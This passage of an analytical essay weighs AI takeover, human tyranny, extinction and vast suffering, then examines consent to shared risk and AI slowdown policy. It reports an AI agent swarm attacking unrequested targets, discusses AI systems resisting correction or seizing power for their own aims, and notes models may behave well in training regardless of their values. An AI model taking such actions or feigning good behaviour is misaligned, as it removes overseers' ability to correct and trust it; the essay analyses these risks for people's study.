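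| AI takeover with survivors | 35% die; the rest live 0.9 times as well | For ever | Billions on Earth, while AI systems take everything else and create nothing of value | Comfortable private lives |
| Vast suffering | Most lives are worse than no life | For ever | Trillions of people, animals or digital minds | Perhaps only an end to it |

The first two rows differ in whether the survivors can rebuild. In 2002, Bostrom worried that people might already have used up too much of the easily accessible coal, oil and minerals. By 2013 he thought anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would not happen. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one leaves people with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild.

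The essay *Varieties of Doom* compares permanent collapse with a lethal AI takeover by offering readers a choice of two buttons. The first has a 15% chance of killing about 95% of people and leaving the survivors without industry until they die out. The second has a 10% chance of killing everyone and leaving the universe to AI successors, who create a future 70% as valuable as the one humans would have created. According to the essay, anyone who judges actions by their consequences should obviously press the second.

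With these figures, the second button is indeed better on the total view. The first loses nearly 15% of the future's value on average, and the second loses only 3%. But the second would be better even if the successors created nothing of value, because it is less likely to go wrong. To compare the outcomes themselves, we have to make the probabilities equal. If each button had a 10% chance of disaster, the second would still be better on the total view, with an average loss of 3% against nearly 10%. A person-affecting theorist would slightly prefer the first, which would kill 9.5% of people on average instead of 10%.

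### Suffering worse than extinction

Some writers use the term s-risk, short for suffering risk, for the chance of a future with suffering on an enormous scale. Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions states "much worse than nonexistence or death" in a note and suggests a further level of severity, "hellish", but he does not explore it, so his classification leaves out what may be the worst outcome.

A sadistic or vengeful ruler could create a future of vast suffering on purpose. It could also be a by-product, if AI systems ran their industries with conscious workers who suffered, or if one powerful agent created suffering to carry out a threat against another. Indifference alone would rarely produce it, so it seems less likely than the other four outcomes, though nobody has a reliable estimate.

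Even a small chance of vast suffering could matter a great deal. If vast suffering were ten times as bad as extinction, a policy that cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points would do no net good if it also raised the chance of vast suffering by half a point. If vast suffering were a thousand times as bad, a rise of 0.005 points would be enough. For someone who thinks suffering could be that bad, the expected-value test is as unreliable as it is when k is tiny.

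A common reason to prefer survival to extinction is that survivors can reconsider. If people later decided, after long and careful thought, that humanity should end, they could still end it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. But this reason applies only while people control their future, and victims of permanent suffering might not be able to end their suffering.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

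In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards the view that a human ruler would be worse than an AI one. Most people who worry about AI takeover assume the opposite.

Davidson starts by comparing average values. People fall far short of their own moral standards, while today's AI models are mostly patient, honest and kind. He thinks this is because evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain by behaving badly. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI system constantly during training and reward it for seeming kind and helpful. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

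But a random person or AI system would not necessarily take over the world, so we have to compare the ones that would. This comparison may favour the human, because we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values. Suppose, with invented figures, that we score values from 0 to 100. People's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60 and AI systems' scores evenly from 20 to 100, and only those who score below 45 seize power. The average AI system scores 60 and the average person 50, but among those who seize power, the AI systems average 32.5 and the people 42.5.

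Davidson draws a graph with the same pattern, then argues that it makes AI takeover look worse than it should. He reasons that whether someone seizes power depends less on their goals than on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, so an AI system with excellent aims might take over to achieve them. A successful AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system corrigible (willing to accept human correction), but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. He also doubts that AI systems would want things that make no sense to people, because he thinks the two learn many of the same concepts.

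The kind of person likely to seize power also makes human rule worse. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson expects anyone who seized the world to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). Such a person might also be cruel out of sadism or revenge, motives that developers would try not to train into an AI system. But a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have fewer practical reasons to hurt anyone.

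Davidson also thinks competence matters a great deal. An AI system able to take over would have to be extremely capable, so it would be less likely than a human ruler to mishandle threats or dangerous technologies. But a human ruler who followed AI advice could do just as well.

Davidson concedes that extrapolating from today's chatbots is too optimistic. Future systems may learn mostly from tasks with automatic scoring, which could teach them to work fast, use resources efficiently and avoid anything unnecessary. If such a system took over, it might waste much of the future. He still expects it to create a lot of value, because developers would also give it some training in kindness.

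The essay also appeared on LessWrong, as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Some readers there argued that the conclusion holds only if it is fairly easy to give AI systems good values, because if it is hard, takeover becomes more likely and the systems that take over will probably have worse values. One reader added that a capable AI system would behave well during training whatever its values, because good behaviour earns rewards. This last objection is the most serious, because the kind behaviour of today's models is Davidson's main evidence about average values.

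Another reader pointed out that an AI takeover is more likely to cause extinction than a human one. Few competent people want humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as love, admiration or even fear, has to come from other people. Someone else replied that a Hitler who no longer needed anyone's cooperation might kill more than 95% of humanity and prefer the company of AI systems. That is possible, but most rulers are not like Hitler. If Greenblatt is right that an AI takeover would kill about half of everyone alive on average, a human ruler would have to destroy about half the value of everyone's remaining life to be as bad for people alive today, even if the AI treated the survivors perfectly.

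Two readers also disagreed about how a dictator would affect distant parts of the universe. One thought that a dictator would rarely care what happened in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well even if life near him was terrible. The other replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send machines to collect their matter and energy for himself. On the total view, this question matters much more than how the ruler treats people on Earth.

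The comparison also depends on who would get the chance to rule. One reader thought that if criminals or a hostile state stole the most capable AI, the typical result would be worse than a typical AI takeover, but that good security would leave better people in control. Another reader observed that efforts to align AI make the most difference in borderline cases, where developers only just succeed or only just fail. A nearly aligned AI would probably keep some human values, so a narrow failure may be milder than the average AI takeover.

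Davidson's conclusion is more plausible for takeovers that people survive than for takeovers in general. An AI system that could have killed everyone but spared them probably cares about people at least a little, or has made a bargain that protects them. Almost any human ruler would spare most people, so we would learn much less about his values from their survival. Davidson's case is strongest on deliberate cruelty and weakest on the number of deaths. On the total view, it depends on what the AI system would do with the rest of the universe.

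### How the order changes with the view

The table ranks the five outcomes and extinction from 1 (least bad) to 6 (worst) on four views. The first two are the total and person-affecting views, as before. On the third, severe suffering counts ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness. The fourth ranks outcomes first by whether people govern themselves or could do so again, and by their welfare only to break ties.

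| Outcome | Total view | Person-affecting view | Priority to suffering | Priority to freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse with recovery | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent collapse | 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Lasting human tyranny | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| AI takeover with survivors | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Extinction | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Vast suffering | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose, as before, that a free future is worth 1,000 units on the total view, only one of them on Earth. Collapse with recovery preserves nearly all of this value. A tyranny that spreads to other planets preserves 700 units, and an AI takeover with survivors preserves 0.9. Permanent collapse preserves far less than that, because fewer people live, they live less well, and they die out sooner. This ranking depends heavily on what the rulers do beyond Earth. AI takeover could move ahead of tyranny if unaligned AI systems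 have moral value comparable to humans, as Barnett holds in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, and vast numbers of them lived good lives beyond Earth.

On the person-affecting view, recovery after 300 years makes no difference to anyone alive today. The catastrophes rank by how much of their remaining lives these people lose, which is about 34% under the tyranny, 42% in the AI takeover, 75% in the collapse with recovery and 95% in the permanent collapse. The tyranny is therefore the least bad. But this order assumes that nobody's life under the tyranny is worse than no life at all, because on this view the harm of such lives adds up over the generations.

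The tyranny ranks much lower on the third view. If its 700 units consist of 850 units of happiness minus 150 units of severe suffering, counting the suffering ten times changes the total to 850 − 1,500, or −650, which is worse than extinction. Any weight above about 5.7 would also make the total negative. Permanent collapse could rank above or below extinction, because it is unclear whether the survivors' hunger and disease would outweigh their happiness. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would rank extinction as the least bad, because an empty world contains no suffering.

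If freedom matters most, permanent collapse looks much better, because no ruler would have permanent power over the survivors, though they might still have kings and slave owners, as many farming societies did. Jaspers treated total domination and extinction as equally dangerous, but others who put freedom first might value the private freedoms that people would keep under a mild AI ruler. The table therefore does not rank tyranny, AI takeover and extinction against each other.

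Only a few rankings hold on all four views. Vast suffering is worse than everything else. Collapse with recovery is less bad than extinction, and less bad than a permanent collapse that kills at least as many people. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would reject these last two rankings, because recovery allows a large population that will sometimes suffer. On all four views, a short tyranny is also better than the same tyranny for ever, provided that free people would live better afterwards. But the order of human tyranny and AI takeover depends on the view, so ranking them requires a moral position as well as a prediction of what the rulers would do.

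### Choosing without an exact ranking

Even a person with settled values may be unable to rank some of these outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future by whether people survive, what their civilisation can do, and how much influence people have over it, but they give no common scale for the three. For example, people might run their own villages but lack antibiotics after a permanent collapse, while in an AI reserve they might have excellent medicine but no say in anything important.

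Suppose you cannot decide which of these two futures is worse. If they were equally bad, any small improvement to the reserve, such as one more healthy year for everyone, would make it the better choice. But you would probably still be unable to decide. Philosophers use this small-improvement argument to argue that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good either. Another possibility is that an exact ranking exists and you just don't know it. In both cases, you need a method of choosing that doesn't require knowing an exact ranking.

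You can start by giving k a range. Suppose you think an AI takeover with survivors is between 0.2 and 0.8 times as bad as extinction, but you can't be more precise. A policy that cuts the chance of extinction by five percentage points and raises the chance of such a takeover by six is better than doing nothing if k is below 5/6, or about 0.83, so it is better throughout your range. If the policy raised the chance of takeover by ten points instead, it would be better only if k were below 0.5, and your range would be too wide to settle whether it is.

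Two of Bostrom's ideas can help in such cases. First, if we are unsure whether a feature such as self-government is valuable in itself but sure that it isn't bad, we have a reason to prefer a future that includes it when all else is equal. Second, we may be badly mistaken about what makes a future good, so it is valuable to keep the ability to learn and change course. This is a reason to favour policies whose mistakes people can correct, but not to favour survival in a permanent reserve, where people could learn what a good future requires but could not bring it about.

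A government that cannot rank some catastrophes also needs to remember its earlier choices. Suppose it cannot rank permanent collapse against either a comfortable AI reserve or a slightly poorer one. It might replace a policy that risks the comfortable reserve with one that risks collapse, and later replace that with one that risks the poorer reserve. Neither change would look like a mistake on its own, but together they would leave the government with a clearly worse risk than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is clearly worse than one it has already given up.

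## May anyone accept such a risk on behalf of everyone?

A government could rank every catastrophe correctly and still have no right to act on its ranking, because nearly all the people whose survival depends on its choice are outside the government, and most live in other countries. Russell raised this problem in 1959, when he asked what right people who preferred death to Communism had to inflict death on everyone else.

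### Those who would rather die

McMahan developed Russell's question into an argument from liberty. People who think domination is worse than annihilation usually think so because they value liberty so highly. But under domination, those who would rather die can still choose to, whereas annihilation kills those who would rather live under domination. Someone who cares about other people's liberty should therefore hesitate to choose annihilation for them.

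In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), Kenny wrote that "better dead than red" may be no more than a personal preference. He would not presume to doubt such a preference, but he doubted that many people shared it. Poland had recently been under martial law, and he asked whether anyone could believe that the Poles had wanted the West to end their suffering by dropping a nuclear bomb on Warsaw.

McMahan's argument works only if the ruler lets people die. Slave traders strung nets along the sides of their ships to stop captives from jumping overboard, and force-fed those who refused to eat. A ruler who wants live subjects has most reason to prevent suicide when life is so bad that many people want to die, so they may not be able to. The AI watchers that Finnveden and his co-authors describe would make prevention much easier. If nobody can escape, both domination and annihilation override some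 people's wishes about whether to live or die.

A ruler could also alter people so that they accept their condition. Nobody would then want to die, even though everyone might be free to. People who would have hated such a life could avoid it only by dying before the ruler changed them, and their grandchildren would never know any other attitude. The contentment of altered people would not show that they had freely accepted domination, because the ruler would have decided what they wanted.

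Even under a mild ruler, suicide gives people only part of what they want. A mother who would die for liberty probably also wants her children to be free, and her death would not free them. But annihilation would kill the children, so suicide's failure to free them does not make annihilation the better choice for her.

The liberty argument also compares outcomes without considering how likely they are. People who would rather live under communist rule than die may still prefer a small chance of death to a much larger chance of domination. A country of such people could vote for deterrence without overriding anyone's preferences, at least within its own borders.

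### Risking your own life

Many people would risk their lives to defend their country. McMahan, like Arendt, denies that this means they should all be willing to risk nuclear destruction for the same purpose. Each person may be willing to risk death only on the assumption that other people will survive if things go badly.

In Lackey's example of the dictator's two lotteries, each person has a 1% chance of dying in either lottery. But if the hundred people were all of humanity, only the shared risk could kill everyone, so a person could consistently accept the separate risk and refuse the shared one.

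This doesn't show that a shared risk is always wrong. If everyone alive understood the risk and agreed to it, none of them could complain, and the only remaining objection would concern the generations who might never exist. But children cannot give that kind of agreement, and many adults would refuse. Unlike people who choose not to join a volunteer army, they would have no way to opt out of a risk of extinction.

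### Lackey's bystanders

In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey argued that nuclear deterrence wrongs the people it endangers, whatever its expected results. He calculated that the countries practising deterrence in 1985 held 33% of the world's population. The other two-thirds lived in countries without nuclear weapons, but they could still starve if soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight.

An obvious reply is that we all endanger strangers, for example by driving. Lackey compared that risk with the risk from nuclear deterrence. American drivers killed about 20,000 people a year, so they would need 10,000 years to kill 200 million, the number he supposed a nuclear winter might kill outside the United States. He asked whether anyone could honestly believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe. By this measure, deterrence is less dangerous to outsiders than driving is to Americans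 only if the chance of a nuclear winter is below one in 10,000 a year.

Drivers also impose similar risks on one another. Lackey borrowed the legal scholar George Fletcher's idea that imposing a risk is fair when the people at risk can impose a similar one in return. Countries without nuclear weapons could not do this, and the nuclear powers were trying hard to keep it that way. Lackey also dismissed the suggestion that the United States had earned some credit by never starting a preventive war, just as drivers don't earn credit for staying sober.

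If a man puts a revolver loaded with one bullet to a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger, he wrongs her even if the gun doesn't fire and she never finds out. Likewise, the fact that the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange doesn't show that deterrence wronged nobody or that the risk was acceptable.

A harder objection is that disarmament would endanger bystanders too, since a Soviet Union with no nuclear rival might conquer more countries. Lackey replied by distinguishing between killing people and failing to save them, a distinction he considered essential to any deontological morality (one based on duties rather than results). The United States would have killed people in India if its missiles caused a famine there, but would only have failed to protect them if it disarmed and the Soviet Union then conquered India.

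This distinction has some force, but it can't justify ignoring consequences altogether. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, defends the more moderate principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy that might lead one's government to do it. Voters who support deterrence therefore authorise a risk of mass killing in their name. McMahan allows this risk if giving up deterrence would have very much worse consequences.

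We can add such a principle to the expected-value test by giving extra weight to the risks a government itself imposes. The invented pause in AI development cut the chance of extinction by four percentage points and raised the chance of domination by ten, so it was better if k was below 0.4. Suppose the extinction risk comes from the country's own AI, the domination risk comes from what a rival might do, and a risk one imposes counts twice as much as a risk one fails to prevent. The threshold then rises to 0.8, and someone who thinks domination is half as bad as extinction (k = 0.5) would switch from opposing the pause to supporting it.

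### Choosing for descendants

Permanently surrendering control to AI would also bind people not yet born. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (Rohlfing, 2023) describes the political scientist Joseph Nye's view that later generations should have about the same chance of surviving as we do, and about the same access to other important goods. If self-government is one of these goods, both surrendering it permanently and gambling with extinction would violate Nye's principle. The principle does not by itself settle which violation is worse.

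The non-identity problem makes it hard to explain how surrender would wrong later generations. They would owe their existence to it, and their lives might be worth living. Kavka wrote about a couple who agree to conceive a child so that they can sell it as a slave and buy a yacht. The child, too, might have a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, but most people still think the couple wrong the child. If they are right, a government could wrong its subjects' descendants by signing away their freedom before they were born.

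Surrendering control to AI may look worse than extinction as a matter of rights, because people who never exist have no rights to violate. McMahan accepts this but thinks it absurd to conclude that an act can be wrong only if it violates somebody's rights. We can fail to give people something enormously good without violating a right.

The reason for the surrender also matters. The couple wanted a yacht, but a government that surrendered because everyone would otherwise probably die could give its subjects' great-grandchildren a reason they might accept, especially if they were glad to be alive. Its case would be much weaker if it had surrendered to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, or to get cheaper goods.

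Every generation binds the next with debts, borders and constitutions, but later generations can usually change them. Surrendering control to AI would therefore wrong later generations much less if they could take it back. Extinction would also take away every later choice, so the objection to binding descendants is not a reason to prefer extinction to losing control.

### People with no vote in AI

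Kavka's couple and the nuclear powers acted on purpose, whereas AI companies do not intend to kill or rule anyone. McMahan's principle about risking deliberate wrongdoing therefore does not fit the companies well, and Kenny's account of recklessness fits better. In a passage that Lackey quotes, Kenny notes that the law can treat an unintended death as murder if the killer showed a reckless disregard for human life.

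*The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned chances of disaster between about 10% and 25% while their companies build more capable AI. Although they foresaw the danger, they can argue that others would build the same systems anyway, perhaps less carefully. If that is true, each company is responsible only for the risk it adds, and a very careful company might even reduce the total. But if five companies each make this excuse, none of them takes responsibility for the risk they create together.

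Kenny discusses a similar excuse from some defenders of deterrence, who said that only the Soviet Union would be to blame if it answered a limited Western nuclear attack by destroying Western cities. He agreed that the Soviet Union would bear most of the blame, but thought a government that foresaw the retaliation and attacked anyway would share it. A company that knows its progress will push rivals to take more risks is in much the same position.

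The philosopher David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, says that we need people's consent to impose some risks on them but not others, and that we sometimes owe them compensation if harm follows. A factory can buy insurance to compensate neighbours it poisons, but no company can compensate anyone for human extinction, and after an AI takeover it would probably have nothing left to pay with. The risk from AI also fails Fletcher's test of fairness, because a farmer in Kenya cannot impose a comparable risk on a company in San Francisco.

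Elected governments have a better claim to decide than companies do, but their authority comes from their own citizens. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. The other 96% cannot vote out a US government that lets companies move too fast, or one that slows them down and lets a rival dominate, so they could object to either policy. If a pause put Taiwan or Poland at greater risk of domination, people there would have had no more say in the pause than a farmer in Kenya has in the race to build AI.

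### What risks would the public accept?

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians that comes close to asking how much risk people would accept. He paraphrases the questions:

| Question, as Noetel describes it | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% said yes |
| Would you support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% said yes |
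| Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half said no |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as one in 30 million. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high, yet about half of the respondents did not rule it out when the question included large benefits. People may want aviation-level safety in general but change their minds when they hear what they would have to give up for it.

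The survey also leaves out domination, since its question was about a delay that would work, not one that might let a rival get ahead. An online poll of Americans by Public First for *Politico*, conducted on 13–15 September 2026, came closer to that issue. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, 43% found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if safety required it, while 37% were willing to take risks to keep the American lead. Sputnik does not give the sample size. Falling behind is also much milder than living under foreign rule, so support might be lower if the question mentioned subjugation.

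In the same poll, 48% agreed with a pause in developing more advanced AI and 31% wanted development to continue. A poll the same month offered different choices and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents could take "pause" to mean either slowing or stopping, so the wording may account for much of the difference.

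People can also believe that a risk exists without refusing it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not put AI in their top two. They may think that voting can't prevent it, or they may not have meant their answer very seriously, but ranking other issues higher does not mean they consent to the risk.

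Pollsters have not yet asked about this trade-off directly, for example by asking people how much they would be willing to raise the chance of living permanently under rulers they could not remove in order to avoid a 1% chance of extinction. But even a clear majority would not settle whether a government may run either risk. If 80% of Australians accepted some risk, the other 20% would face it too, along with Australian children and billions of foreigners whom nobody had asked.

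Democracies let majorities impose risks on minorities, for example by building nuclear power stations. People who lose the vote can campaign to close the station later, or move away from it. They could do neither after extinction or permanent domination, so a majority has less authority to impose these risks than ordinary ones.

Requiring everyone to agree would not work either, because every policy, including doing nothing, would override somebody's refusal. Some people would refuse any added risk of extinction, others any added risk of domination, and people with fatal diseases might refuse a delay in research that could save them. Lack of consent cannot rule out every risk, but it does give a government reason to accept a somewhat worse expected result for its own citizens if that greatly reduces the danger to people who have no say.

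## Which present decisions trade one risk against the other?

Hook denied that the West had to choose between surrender and nuclear war. People who argue about AI policy disagree about whether they face a similar choice between domination and extinction. A policy trades one risk for the other if it makes extinction less likely and domination more likely. But we can support a policy that makes both less likely without knowing how bad domination is.

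| Decision | What supporters expect | What opponents expect |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down while a rival state carries on | Extinction less likely, domination hardly more likely | Domination by the rival more likely, extinction hardly less likely |
| Delay AI that could also cure diseases | Extinction less likely | Extinction hardly less likely, and many deaths from disease in the meantime |
| Ban superintelligence and police the ban | Extinction and AI takeover less likely | Tyranny by the enforcers more likely |
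| Give AI systems property or power | Violent takeover less likely | Gradual disempowerment more likely |

### Racing a rival state

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

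Amodei expects a slowdown to make loss of control less likely, and a full stop to make domination by an authoritarian state more likely. A slowdown can reduce the risk of losing control without raising the risk of domination only if it is shorter than the American lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his November essay, where he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants a slowdown of a year or two, which is longer than that.

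He proposes that companies and governments coordinate. In the September plan, outside evaluators work inside each AI company, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He would keep export controls on China in the meantime.

Export controls might also lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If the controls added a year to the lead, American companies could spend that year on safety. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies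 were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, as China tried to build its own supply, an effort he thought was probably many years behind.

Racing could also make both disasters more likely. It leaves less time for safety work, and an American company or government that won the race might use its AI to rule everyone else. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example as a leading AI developer encourages others to race to superintelligence too.

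Amodei replies that setting an example works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This is some evidence that good practices spread, but not that they spread fast enough to make up for the extra speed. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less effectively.

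In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow AI development on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it does not ask for a slowdown. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that a slowdown would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

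In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on risks and benefits (*Urgent*, 2026). According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

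None of this limits how fast either country builds AI, and Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead. The military agreement could still reduce both risks a little if the two governments honor it. A human who has to approve an attack might stop a war that began by mistake, or refuse a tyrant's order. But one loyal officer could approve everything, so this is weak protection.

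### How likely is China to get there first?

We can apply the threshold test from the Cold War discussion to a slowdown, using invented figures. Suppose that if the United States races, the chance of extinction is 10% and China has no chance of getting to powerful AI first. If the United States slows down alone for a year or two, China has a 30% chance of getting there first. If it does, the chance of extinction is 12%, because China has hurried, and the chance of lasting Chinese domination is 40%. If the United States still gets there first, the chance of extinction is 5%.

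The overall chance of extinction with the slowdown is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 12%, or 7.1%. The slowdown lowers extinction risk by 2.9 percentage points and raises domination risk by 12 percentage points (0.3 × 40%), so it is the better policy if k is below 2.9/12, or about 0.24.

People dispute all four estimates behind this result. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

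| Estimate | Low | Middle | High | Threshold at low | Threshold at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if the US slows down and still gets there first | 3% | 5% | 8% | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Extinction risk if China gets there first | 8% | 12% | 20% | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Chance that China gets there first | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.08 | 0.03 |
| Chance that China then dominates | 20% | 40% | 70% | 0.48 | 0.14 |

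Suppose someone thinks domination is between 0.2 and 0.8 times as bad as extinction. Anywhere in that range, they should support the slowdown if there is a 10% chance that China gets there first and oppose it if the chance is 60%. No other estimate in the table can produce both results. This chance matters so much because, as it rises, the slowdown removes less extinction risk and adds more domination risk.

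Someone as sceptical as Bauschard might give a Chinese lead only a 10% chance of becoming domination. That raises the threshold to 0.97, so that person should support the slowdown.

The calculation also leaves out the risk of dictatorship in the United States. If a slowdown gave democracies time to pass better laws, and this cut the chance of an American dictatorship from 8% to 4%, the slowdown would add only 8 percentage points of domination risk overall, and the threshold would rise to 0.36. If the chance started higher and fell by more than 12 points, the slowdown would reduce domination risk overall, and there would be no trade-off.

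A longer slowdown changes several estimates at once, because it allows more time for safety work but also gives China more time to catch up. The next table compares four policies, using the same 12% and 40% for the case where China gets there first.

| Policy | Extinction risk if the US gets there first | Chance that China gets there first | Overall extinction risk | Domination risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
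| Race | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Slow down alone for six months | 8% | 5% | 8.2% | 2% |
| Slow down alone for several years | 3% | 60% | 8.4% | 24% |
| Slow down for several years by agreement | 3% | 10% | 3.9% | 4% |

On these figures, a long slowdown by one country is worse than a short one on both counts. The extra safety work does little good if China probably builds the AI instead. An agreement is better than racing for anyone whose k is below about 1.5, even with a 10% chance that China cheats and builds the AI first.

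This helps explain why Lifland, who thinks safety needs many years, considers a deal so important. He would pause AI development before the talks, partly to show China that the United States is serious. That may be worth giving up some of the lead if it makes a deal much more likely. The strongest objection is that China could draw out the talks while it builds quickly. A government could limit that danger by setting a date to resume development, well before it expected to lose the lead.

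### What does a delay cost?

In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland himself thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

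Two or three days is very little, as critics can fairly say, but for the same reason the delay barely shortens the American lead and hardly makes domination more likely. If Anthropic uses the six weeks well, better alignment makes AI takeover less likely, and better security makes it harder for China to steal the model. Both risks then fall, so the delay does not trade one against the other.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a more capable new model to help build the next ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly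 worse. Lifland gives similar figures, but both calculations rely on his group's model of AI progress, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Four months is well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. But it fits within a lead of 6 to 12 months, and he would let a government agency extend the wait substantially.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers all this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50. After the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He wants development to stop. If catastrophe is as close as he thinks, he is right that slowing down would not prevent it. But other developers would have to stop too, because their AI also puts everyone on Earth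 at risk.

Barnett's objection, that people would die of diseases AI could have cured, would apply even if every country stopped. He supposes that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would lose 680 million lives, or about 8.3% of everyone alive, to reduce the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. That would be a very bad trade for people alive today. To be worthwhile for them, the pause would have to reduce extinction risk by more than 8.3 percentage points.

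The arithmetic is right, but the assumption about medicine is extreme. Even a superintelligent AI might need years to test drugs and get them to a village in Chad, and it would not prevent every accident. Suppose instead that AI would give each person ten more good years, on top of the 40 that the average person has left. The pause would then lose 6.8 billion years of life, while extinction would lose 410 billion, so the pause would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1.7 percentage points. A ten-year pause could much more plausibly achieve that, though it is not certain to. Governments could also allow AI built only for medicine and pause the rest, which would save some of the people Barnett is worried about.

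Counting future generations also changes how much a pause must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. In the earlier example of a future lasting 10,000 years, losing all the benefits of AI for ten years would forfeit at most a thousandth of the future's value, so a pause would have to lower extinction risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Human extinction would lose much less of that value if AI successors made good use of the future, as Barnett thinks they might. Like Anthropic's delay, a worldwide pause may not involve trading extinction risk against the risk of domination. It saves future people, but some people alive now would die without the medical advances it delays. Cold War philosophers did not have to consider this tradeoff because nobody expected such advances from nuclear weapons.

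Barnett's objection is much weaker against a short delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so if Anthropic's delay postponed a cure for all causes of death by two and a half days, about 430,000 more people would die. Among people alive today, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, but six weeks of work on alignment and security could plausibly achieve it.

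### A ban and its police

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that survival might require mass surveillance. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials. Since a few people in any large population want to kill as many others as they can, cities would soon be destroyed.

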